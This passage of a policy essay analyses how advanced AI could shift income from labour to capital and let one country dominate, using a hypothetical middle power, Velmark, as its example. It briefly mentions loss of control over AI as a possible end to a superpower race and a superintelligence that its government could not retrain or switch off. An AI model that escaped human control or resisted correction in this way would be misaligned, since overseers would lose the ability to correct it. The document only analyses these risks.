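Suppose capital starts with 33 per cent of income, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's is about 0.49, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, the ratio rises tenfold to 4.9 and capital's share reaches about 83 per cent. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to 0.0049 and capital's share drops to about 0.5 per cent. If σ is 1, the shares don't change. The other results in the table use the same function and the same hundredfold rise.

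| Elasticity (σ) | Capital's share of income | Output per worker, as a multiple of the start | Wage, as a multiple of the start | Return on each unit of capital, compared with the start | Output lost if everyone stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | Almost nothing | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 15.8 | 4.0 | 40% | 31% |
| 5 | 95% | 26.6 | 1.9 | 77% | 6% |
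| Perfect substitutes | 98% | 33.7 | 1.0 | 100% | 2% |

The last column is a rough measure of bargaining power, because it compares output with and without workers. Clayton and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to measure a hegemon's power over a foreign firm. If σ is 2, workers earn four times as much after the rise as before, but a stoppage by all of them would cut output by only 31 per cent, down from 89 per cent at the start.

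Wages never fall in the table because the function has only two inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI and other machines as separate inputs. In that model, more AI raises wages if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is below about 3 and lowers them if it is higher.

Past estimates of σ favour workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They accept this but expect AI to change σ by doing the jobs that machines have always needed people for. Historical data can't settle whether it will, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that σ may not be a stable quantity. The dispute is about whether some important work will remain that only people can do. If it does, it will limit the rest of production, and the people who do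 it will earn more as machines multiply.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it would approach 100 per cent. He points out that investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers the machines' loss of value and the reward savers want for waiting. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year as better models appear. If savers want another 3 per cent, every new machine would have to earn 33 per cent a year, however many already existed. In the table, a hundredfold rise in capital cuts the return on each unit to 40 per cent of its original level if σ is 2, so investors might well stop before that point. Capital's share could then settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

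This is a good answer to the claim that nearly everything will end up with the heirs of today's rich, but it is much less reassuring about workers' bargaining power. With σ at 2 and capital's share at 80 per cent, output would fall by 36 per cent if every worker stopped work, so workers would already have lost most of the leverage they had at the start.

### Whether people will keep paying for people

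Machines might never replace some workers because customers want a person. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they heard there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print, but their offers for the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks a similar preference could preserve many ordinary jobs. AI might do all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis while patients still paid for a person to deliver the diagnosis.

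Trammell, in the same interview, imagined a Mongolian in the distant past trying to predict what a rich society would buy. The Mongolian might expect horses, yurts and yogurt to become plentiful, and people to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Trammell expects new machine-made goods to have the same effect, though he granted that "it could go either way".

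If people instead tired of machine-made goods, prices could fall faster than quantities grew, and capital's share of total income would fall. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) repeats the economist's thought experiment about the extreme case, in which capital becomes as abundant as air and earns nothing.

Having a job wouldn't necessarily give people bargaining power. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, but people still do some of it because it isn't essential to growth. Wages tend towards the cost of the compute that could do the same job, and labour's share of income tends to zero. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, all the standard economic models of automation predict the same fall in labour's share if automation goes far enough.

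Human work would protect people in general only if customers wanted many jobs done by a person, and wanted this more than the next new product. Those customers would also need money of their own. If a few thousand families owned most of the capital, personal service could employ millions of people who all depended on those families. This was still a question about the future in mid-2026, when Imas saw almost no effect of AI in American employment data apart from somewhat slower growth in jobs for junior programmers.

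### Who controls the leading developers

Much of the income from AI would first reach the companies that build it, so it matters who controls them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without getting any votes or a board seat.

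Even a very large investor can therefore have a claim on Anthropic's profits but no formal say in its decisions. This partly protects the company from investors who want faster growth at the expense of safety. It also means that the public has to rely on trustees it has no part in selecting. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, so that any profits beyond the cap would go to its non-profit parent for the benefit of humanity. Drago and Laine observed in April 2025 that the company was trying to remove this cap, and OpenAI removed it that October. The non-profit still appointed the board and held about 26 per cent of the shares after the change.

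Governments, customers and competitors constrain both companies, but employees may be a stronger check than any of these. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board took him back within days. The employees had this power because OpenAI could not replace them, though they used it to keep a leader rather than restrain one. As AI does more of the research and programming at a laboratory, the laboratory's leaders will need fewer employees who could threaten to leave.

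### Spreading the ownership of capital

If income moves from wages to capital, people could protect themselves by owning capital. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Most people's main asset is a house, which can't be used in automated production. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and small investors can rarely buy into them.

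Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital that takes a larger share from larger fortunes. It would have to be global, because owners would otherwise build their next factories in countries that didn't tax them. Albrecht objects that even a global tax would hurt workers, since people can avoid it by saving less. Companies would then build fewer machines and wages would fall, most of all where machines replace workers easily. This is a serious loss while most people live on wages, but Albrecht leaves out what the government would do with the money. Once most income comes from capital, payments to workers from the tax could easily exceed the wages they lose.

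In *Dos Capital*, Zvi recounts that the economist Tom Holden would rather tax spending because that discourages investment less. Trammell and Patel reply that only transferring capital itself would spread power as well as income.

A government could also give people shares instead of a monthly payment. Imas prefers this to a basic income because it makes people owners rather than dependants of whoever wins the next election. It works only if the shares are in the right companies. A citizen with Anthropic stock would gain nothing if a little-known robotics firm ended up with the profits. Owning shares in many companies reduces that risk, and Trammell thinks this is already fairly easy, especially if the leading AI companies sell shares to the public. The plan also depends on people keeping their shares, and the poorest would be under the most pressure to sell.

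A public wealth fund like Norway's avoids both problems because it invests for everyone and nobody can sell their share. But the government controls the fund, so people again depend on politicians to pay out the returns.

A company could also promise in advance to give away part of any profits above an extreme threshold. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is such a promise. The threshold might be 1 per cent of world output, which is more than $1 trillion a year and several times what any company has yet earned. A company gives up little by signing while such profits are a distant prospect, but if it earned them it would have a strong reason to find a way out. OpenAI's cap on returns was a similar promise, and it lasted about six years. The clause would need courts willing and able to enforce it against a company richer than most governments.

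All these schemes also assume that the state will keep respecting the property and votes of people it doesn't need. Zvi finds it odd to expect today's property rights to survive such a change. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, because people who are no longer necessary for production might still be able to destroy it, for instance with an engineered virus, and a political system that took this into account could give them a say. Kulveit replied that a virus would threaten people much more than it would threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government afraid of such attacks would have reason to want fewer people. Kulveit's argument is stronger, because a threat to kill one's neighbours is a poor basis for democracy.

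Drago and Laine doubt that laws and institutions could hold by themselves, so they want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Trammell and Patel consider this hopeless in the long run, because someone will eventually profit from building machines that replace people. Even a delay of a decade or two could still matter a great deal. Norway was already a democracy when its oil money arrived, and workers who can still stop an economy by striking are in a much better position to demand shares in it.

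## The argument that weaker states could fall behind for good

Votes and shares might protect people inside a producer state, but Velmark's citizens have no vote in the countries that supply their AI. Their best hope is to copy the technology, as earlier latecomers did. The Industrial Revolution opened a wide gap between the countries that industrialised and the rest, but Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China later closed much of it, because adopting a machine is far cheaper than inventing it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws a parallel between the Industrial Revolution and AI, and says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance.

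Several works from 2025 and 2026 argue that this route could close. Most of them assume either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. A country that got such AI first might invent things faster than others could copy them and build factories faster than others could staff them. If it also became strong enough to disarm all other countries, none of them could resist it.

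### How a lead could feed on itself

Better AI can do better AI research, which produces better AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses an estimate that software improvements currently have the effect of doubling a developer's compute about every six months. Automating the research might make this three to six times faster. The same delay would then matter more, as with the lag of open models. At four times today's pace, a six-month lead in software would let a developer get 16 times as much out of each chip as its follower, rather than twice as much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". But 16 times the effective compute doesn't make a model 16 times as useful, and research may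 slow down as the easier discoveries run out.

Automated industry could compound too. If robots could build and run factories, including the ones that make robots, growth would depend mainly on how much output was reinvested. Suppose a country's machines produce goods worth 60 per cent of their own value each year. Ignoring wear, a country that reinvests a quarter of this output grows by 15 per cent a year, and one that reinvests half grows by 30 per cent. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that authoritarian governments might grow faster because they can sustain a higher savings rate or ignore environmental rules. The country with the best AI would therefore not necessarily pull ahead.

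Copying works against both processes, and Sytsma's model shows how the two forces compare. It has a leader and a follower. Write x for the gap in the quality of their AI and z for the gap in how widely they use it. In the simplest version, after the initial head start is over,

$$\dot{x}=-ax+\beta z \qquad\qquad \dot{z}=\rho x-bz$$

Here a is the rate at which the first gap fades as the follower copies the leader, and b is the rate at which the second fades as the leader runs out of new uses. β measures how much the leader's AI improves through use, and ρ how much better AI increases use. The gaps grow without limit if βρ is larger than ab. Suppose each gap would fade at 20 per cent a year by itself. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps eventually shrink by about 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, they grow by about 10 per cent a year. A lead can therefore keep growing even though knowledge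 leaks to the follower and no AI improves itself.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values, and the gap closed in only 20 to 24 per cent of them. That share reflects the choice of values and is not a forecast. Sytsma drew the rate at which a lead in AI quality grows or fades from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so five-eighths of the runs assumed that such a lead reinforces itself. Those runs accounted for 96 per cent of the cases in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In nearly all the remaining cases, the leader reinvested its extra income in hardware. Regardless of how likely each value is, the simulations show that a country can fall far behind without a runaway improvement in AI, though this takes longer and is easier to stop.

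### From a quarter of the world's output to nearly all of it

A hundredfold gap after 20 years, starting from equality, means that the leader grows about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. This is enormous by historical standards. To see what it would do to the whole world, suppose a leading country produces 26 per cent of world output, roughly the US share today. Its output grows by 30 per cent a year, a common benchmark for explosive growth, while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. If s is the leader's share after t years, then

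$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{0.26}{0.74}\left(\frac{1.30}{1.03}\right)^{t}$$

The leader passes half of world output after about four and a half years, 90 per cent after about 14 and 99 per cent after about 24, provided its lead lasts that long.

| What happens | Leader's share after 14 years | Leader's share after 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| The leader grows at 30% and the rest at 3% throughout | 90% | 99% |
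| The same, but the leader grows at only 10% | 47% | 63% |
| The leader's advantage in growth halves every three years as its methods spread | 48% | 49% |
| The lead lasts three years, then everyone grows at the same rate | 41% | 41% |
| The lead lasts three years, then the rest grow at 30% and the leader at 20% until they have caught up | 26% | 26% |

In the fourth row, the rest of the world comes to grow as fast as the leader but never regains the share it lost. The leader is much bigger than before, but still smaller than everyone else together. In the last row, latecomers grow faster than the leader because they can copy what the leader has already worked out, as Japan and China did. They regain their old share within about nine years of starting.

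The example also shows that a country can fall behind without becoming poorer. After 24 years in the first row, output outside the leading country has doubled, while the leader's has grown more than 500-fold. Velmark could have better hospitals than it does now but almost no influence in the world. Even if each unit of output needed only a tenth as much energy as today, the leader would need over 50 times as much energy as it uses now.

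### Forethought's case for one country outgrowing the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) goes further than the example, because it expects growth itself to accelerate. Output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output, so a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

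where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets the pace. Suppose one economy is eight times as large as another, and k is such that the larger one would double in 20 years. By then it would be 15 times as large as the smaller one, and after 35 years 57 times. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period before some resource runs out.

If the United States has 25 per cent of world output and the other countries trade freely with one another, together they form a larger economy and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind, and thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain would give the United States about 70 per cent.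 The United States and its allies together already have more than half. In the growth example, a five-year lead would take the United States past half on its own, but a three-year lead would not.

Forethought also considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could do it. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of factories and robots. If these doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Forethought originally expected them to double about once a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software improves dramatically first.

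Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. It calls its conclusions tentative and thinks that one country could dominate only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### Factories, copying and spies

Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity because factories had to reorganise around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the dispute over whether AI would take as long. Sceptics argue that robots, factories and power lines take time to build, however good the designs. Others argue that sufficiently capable AI might solve the problems that slow its own adoption, which electricity never did. The sceptics have the better evidence because every earlier technology supports their view, although none of those technologies could do research.

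Delay helps latecomers only if they can use the time to catch up. A factory that takes three years to build holds up the leader as well, and if everyone faces the same delay, the example just takes longer to reach the same outcome. In the second row of the table, at 10 per cent growth, the leader still reaches 99 per cent of world output, though only after about 86 years. But a longer process gives more chances for something to go wrong for the leader.

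Copying is the more serious obstacle. Forethought observes that OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Rivals can also train on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and take apart any robot they can get. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. American companies would fight such a ban because Chinese competitors could take their customers.

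The leader also faces the difficulty that even advanced AI needs machines, materials and people to carry out its plans, and most of these are outside the United States. In Forethought's example, American AI instructs workers in German factories to build better robots, which remain in Germany and build the next generation. If several American developers compete for the work, the German owners might keep most of the profit. This is encouraging for Germany, but less so for Velmark, which has few factories. The example also assumes that the owners don't sell, but American companies could use their profits from AI to buy the factories. They could also instruct their AI not to help foreign firms learn how it works.

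On LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reply argues that leaks and spying would dwindle once AI did all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. It adds that a developer further ahead would be harder to hack. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a strict trade embargo. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites others who think spying would make any lead short-lived.

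The reply may be right about a laboratory that keeps its AI entirely to itself, but a secret model earns nothing from foreign customers, and the factories that would make its owner rich need customers or a very large domestic economy. The leader would have to choose between selling its best AI, which helps others catch up, and withholding it, which loses revenue and gives others a strong reason to support a competitor. So far developers have mostly sold their best AI, and the open models that followed have stayed within months of the frontier. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, calls this a "rubber-band dynamic" and expects it to last only as long as imitators can keep up with the firms trying to stop them.

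### The leader's own dependence

No country can make advanced chips alone. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML has learned about lithography over decades. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Even then, a leading country that already had more than half of world output would stay ahead, because the others' output would fall too and the leader would still be in front as they all recovered. The leader might also cut its ties gradually, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

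Much therefore depends on how long suppliers can hold the leader back. In their *Foreign Affairs* article *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) regard ASML as the best kind of asset for a middle power, because every advanced chip factory needs continuing access to its machines and expertise. A country that sells its data, by contrast, may then have nothing left to bargain with. AI Scenarios is more pessimistic in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). It accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme, but expects the superpowers to develop domestic supply chains in "a handful of years".

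Nobody has yet built an equivalent of ASML, though China has strong reasons to try, so "a handful" looks optimistic for the superpowers unless AI does much of the engineering. If it did, the suppliers would lose their leverage over the leader just as it was pulling ahead. In Sytsma's simulations, the timing of the response matters more than its strength. The follower could restrict the leader's chip access and capacity to expand once the leader's income reached five times its own. At medium strength, these restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 68 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of the cases with it. Velmark makes no part of a chip, so it could benefit only if the countries that do were willing to act before the gap was obvious.

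RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the gap between middle powers and great powers will grow, contrary to what many middle powers hope. It also predicts that the leading states will still need other countries' resources, which would frustrate any plan to turn an AI lead into dominance. On this view, Velmark could become weaker even if no single country became dominant.

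### Technological vassalage and the Vassal's Wager

Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that even without superintelligence, the AI revolution could leave much of the world in "technological vassalage". They focus on countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom. In their account, more compute makes better models, which attract users, whose payments buy more compute. Countries outside this cycle suffer harm from AI, including lost jobs and more cybercrime, whether or not they share the benefits. Their tax revenue from AI is uncertain, and foreign developers have little reason to listen to their regulators.

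Winter-Levy and Leicht also write that "AI capabilities cannot be stockpiled", because every query needs a working connection to foreign infrastructure. This is true of closed models but not of open weights, which can be downloaded, though a downloaded model goes out of date. They say the severity of the trap depends on how much being out of date matters. If followers can keep imitating the frontier a year or so later, and a year makes little difference in business or war, the trap is mild. They call enduring marginalisation avoidable, so their argument is about long rather than permanent dependence.

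AI Scenarios argues that weaker states could fall behind permanently. It assumes that countries fail to agree on a way to prevent dangerous AI, and that AI takes over the work that limits the speed of AI research. From then on, how good a country's best AI is at improving AI determines everything else. The superpowers race, and the race ends in one of three ways: a superpower wins and dominates the world permanently, a rival that sees it is losing attacks first and starts a major war, or everyone loses control of the AI, which could cause human extinction.

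Middle powers can't win this race and have little power to stop it. Some have nuclear weapons, but AI Scenarios doubts that these would help, because a country can't easily say which step in a laboratory would justify a nuclear strike. It therefore expects some middle powers to try a "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, the wager would succeed about 24 per cent of the time.

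That makes the wager look worse than it is, because a neutral country would need most of the same luck. Staying out of an alliance would not protect Velmark from a world war or uncontrolled AI, or make the winner any kinder. An ally also risks backing the loser and gives up whatever freedom the alliance requires. In return, it gets goodwill that it cannot enforce. According to AI Scenarios, vassals would have "absolutely no recourse" against a superpower with superintelligence.

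Forethought raises the related problem that a winning bloc could itself split. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of world output, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Junior members of a winning bloc could be excluded next, and those who foresee this may refuse to join, though a shared ideology or commitments that AI could enforce might reassure them. The first bloc would be hard to organise among governments that already disagree about trade.

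### Whether superior AI could disarm everyone else

International relations scholars use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy by giving one state what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. A country that keeps them on submarines and mobile launchers can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so a state seeking domination would need AI that could find and destroy all of them, or a missile defence that stopped every missile.

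The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks such efforts could fail against countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar point about conventional war: AI that could simulate a battle perfectly might find the best way through prepared defences, but "the cheapest route would still be far from free". Rendall and colleagues reply that guessing at the limits of superintelligence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but not a reason to think that disarming a rival would work. An attacker that destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's missiles would still face the rest, and it could not test its plan beforehand.

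Velmark has no nuclear weapons, so the question for it is mostly whether other powers would still protect it. Either producer state could defeat it today, but each is restrained in part by the other and by the consequences of alarming other countries. If one producer state could safely ignore the other, Velmark could no longer turn to a rival for protection, even though its own army would be no weaker.

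Rivals might stop a state's bid for dominance before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could deter states from making such a bid, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival racing for supremacy could begin with cyberattacks on its AI projects and, if those failed, attack its data centres.

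The comparison with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. Unlike a missile launch, an AI laboratory's progress is hard to see from outside and hard to measure even from inside. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a programme, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They also think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and clear evidence of an AI programme rapidly improving itself might provoke a similar response. Rendall and colleagues think a race would also make war over Taiwan more likely, because so many advanced chips come from there.

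In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, an approach the superpowers used to stabilise their nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. An enemy gains less from an attack that its victim can ride out. But resilient data centres would also be harder to sabotage, so the more this policy succeeded, the less Mutual Assured AI Malfunction could deter a bid for dominance. Deterrence between superpowers would in any case protect Velmark only indirectly, by keeping two suppliers in existence, and would not give it any influence over them.

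### Whether a dominant state would be generous

A dominant country could easily afford to help others. In the growth example, after 24 years it could double everyone else's income by giving away about 1 per cent of its own. It might do this out of conviction, or because its voters insisted. But the recipients would depend on the country choosing to keep giving, and they would have less to offer in return each year. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon limits its demands because its customers could otherwise leave. A state that produced 99 per cent of world output would lose little if they left.

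Forethought addresses this problem in its later advice to middle powers. It starts from a much more confident prediction than the earlier essay, that US companies will probably build superintelligence first and that this could give the United States about 99 per cent of world output. It advises middle powers to use their leverage while the United States still needs their help against China. They would first secure continued access to the best AI, and then get superintelligence that would refuse to help any country crush another. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, and would give up only the option of conquering other countries.

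A peaceful country would give up little by making this promise, but the promise would be very hard to make binding. Forethought concedes that the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or bomb the data centres it ran on. It would therefore have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, and foreign inspectors would have to confirm that no group of people could take it back. Doing that for its allies' sake would be a much greater risk than the one they were asking it to remove. Partial versions, such as military AI designed to obey international law, are more realistic, but a later government could undo them.

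### What would make dependence permanent

For Velmark to become dependent for a long time, it would only have to lose its engineers and its alternatives while the leader stayed a few years ahead. This could happen without robots that build robots or the defeat of China. For the dependence to be permanent, the leader would have to stay ahead until it no longer needed anyone, with no rival able to copy or stop it, and every later chance of recovery would also have to fail.

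One such chance arises because technology presumably has physical limits, and a leader that reaches them stops improving while others continue to catch up. Forethought accepts that even a country with 90 per cent of world output might lose its lead this way, unless it had used the lead to take something that others could not later copy. It suggests the solar system as a candidate. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology. This is physically possible, but too remote for Velmark's government to sensibly plan for.

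Political change in dominant states could also give weaker states a chance to recover. Dominant states have broken up, lost interest in distant possessions or changed their minds after an election. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would very probably use it to entrench its influence, because otherwise another state might gain the same advantage later. That motive is plausible, but successive leaders would also have to want entrenchment, and officials would have to carry it out. AI soldiers and administrators that never refused an order would remove much of the need for officials' cooperation, so people's loss of bargaining power within a dominant state also matters to the countries that depend on it. If citizens could still replace their government, the state might choose to release those countries. Sytsma, whose model comes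 closest to describing an irreversible gap, says that even a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent.

Weaker countries could also lose their leverage if stronger ones no longer needed anything from them. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on the Global South, points out that colonial powers needed the labour and resources of the places they exploited, whereas an economy run by AGI might need neither. In the paper's worst case, "From Exploitation to Irrelevance", poor regions have nothing that the powerful want to buy or seize, so a strike or an export ban would achieve nothing. The paper considers an outcome between this and universal abundance more plausible, in which today's inequalities intensify. The leading country would then still want some things from abroad, and the countries that supplied them could still threaten to withhold them.

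## Present gain against later security in chip sales, cheap access and racing

Countries that make something the leading AI country still needs can bargain with it, unless they have already sold that advantage or let it lapse. They usually lose it through decisions that look sensible at the time, because the gain is immediate and the later loss is uncertain. The leading country makes a similar choice when it sells chips to a possible rival, as does a developer that skips safety tests to stay ahead. Some of these decisions are short-sighted and others are right, depending on how the immediate gain compares with the size and likelihood of the later loss.

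### Limits on who could buy American chips

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China and other adversaries were still barred from buying them. All other countries, including India and almost two dozen NATO members, could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that after an agreement with Washington. *Silent Saboteurs* (Rhodium Group, 2025) gives the exact limit without an agreement as 790 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of computing speed.

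The limits would hardly have affected Velmark, whose hospitals and tax office need far fewer chips than were allowed. They mattered to countries that wanted to train frontier models or host the largest data centres. American cloud companies that met security requirements could exceed a country's limit, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

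The rules grew out of a negotiation over advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates, which had needed US licences for them since 2023. G42, an Emirati technology company, got access only after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. The Framework was meant to offer everyone standard terms of this kind.

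Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the AI diffusion rule, and Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* also argued that the chip limits would backfire. The industry mainly warned that middle-tier countries would turn to China for chips. Biden officials replied that China had few to spare. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips, and Chinese buyers were still smuggling in Western ones. This was a good answer in 2025, but it holds only until China can meet its own demand.

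The Trump administration never enforced the Framework. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, announced that it would rescind it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the Framework would burden companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau formally removed most of the Framework only in November 2026.

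A few days before the announcement, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* against replacing general rules with separate deals. They expected officials to get stuck in dozens of negotiations and either delay exports by accident or give away valuable technology for "illusory trade concessions".

The first big deals came that same month, in the Gulf. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the United States agreed to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and that the two countries planned a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi and American companies agreed on more than $80 billion of investment. The Emirates could import ten times as many chips in one year as the Framework's basic limit allowed in three, although the Framework would have let approved Emirati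 companies exceed that limit.

Egan supports such deals as long as the most powerful computing stays in the United States and its closest allies, because they bring undecided countries closer to the United States and leave less room for Chinese suppliers. This may be hard to ensure, since the Gulf states have the energy and money to outbuild the United States. However, a data centre needs new chips every few years. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, as Albrecht suggested, only about a third is left after three years, and the Emirates would have to keep buying from the same supplier.

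### Selling to China, stopping and selling again

The case for selling is much more doubtful when the customer is China. The Biden administration banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed weaker ones that met the limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped sales of one of these, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. It later allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. Those chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

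Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping to China after selling $2.4 billion of chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). This time the company stopped even though the US government still allowed the sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

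Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, argues that chip sales to China give up the US lead for short-term profit. Since the 2022 ban, the US share of AI computing power has risen from 51 to 74 per cent, while China's has fallen from 33 to 14 per cent. The ban can't explain all of this shift, because American companies were also spending enormous sums on US data centres. But Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

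The US government earned little from the sales. A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion is $600 million, or about 0.002 per cent of US GDP. If the chips cost $30,000 each, China got about 80,000 of them, more than the Framework's basic limit would have allowed India over three years.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia when it won permission to sell the H200, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The reasoning is that if Nvidia keeps selling there, Chinese developers who build on its software will find it hard to leave, and Huawei will have fewer customers to pay for its next chip. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a hegemon may sell at a discount to keep competitors small. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, cites experts who think American pressure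 could speed up China's move to domestic chips, though the Chinese government would like Washington to believe that.

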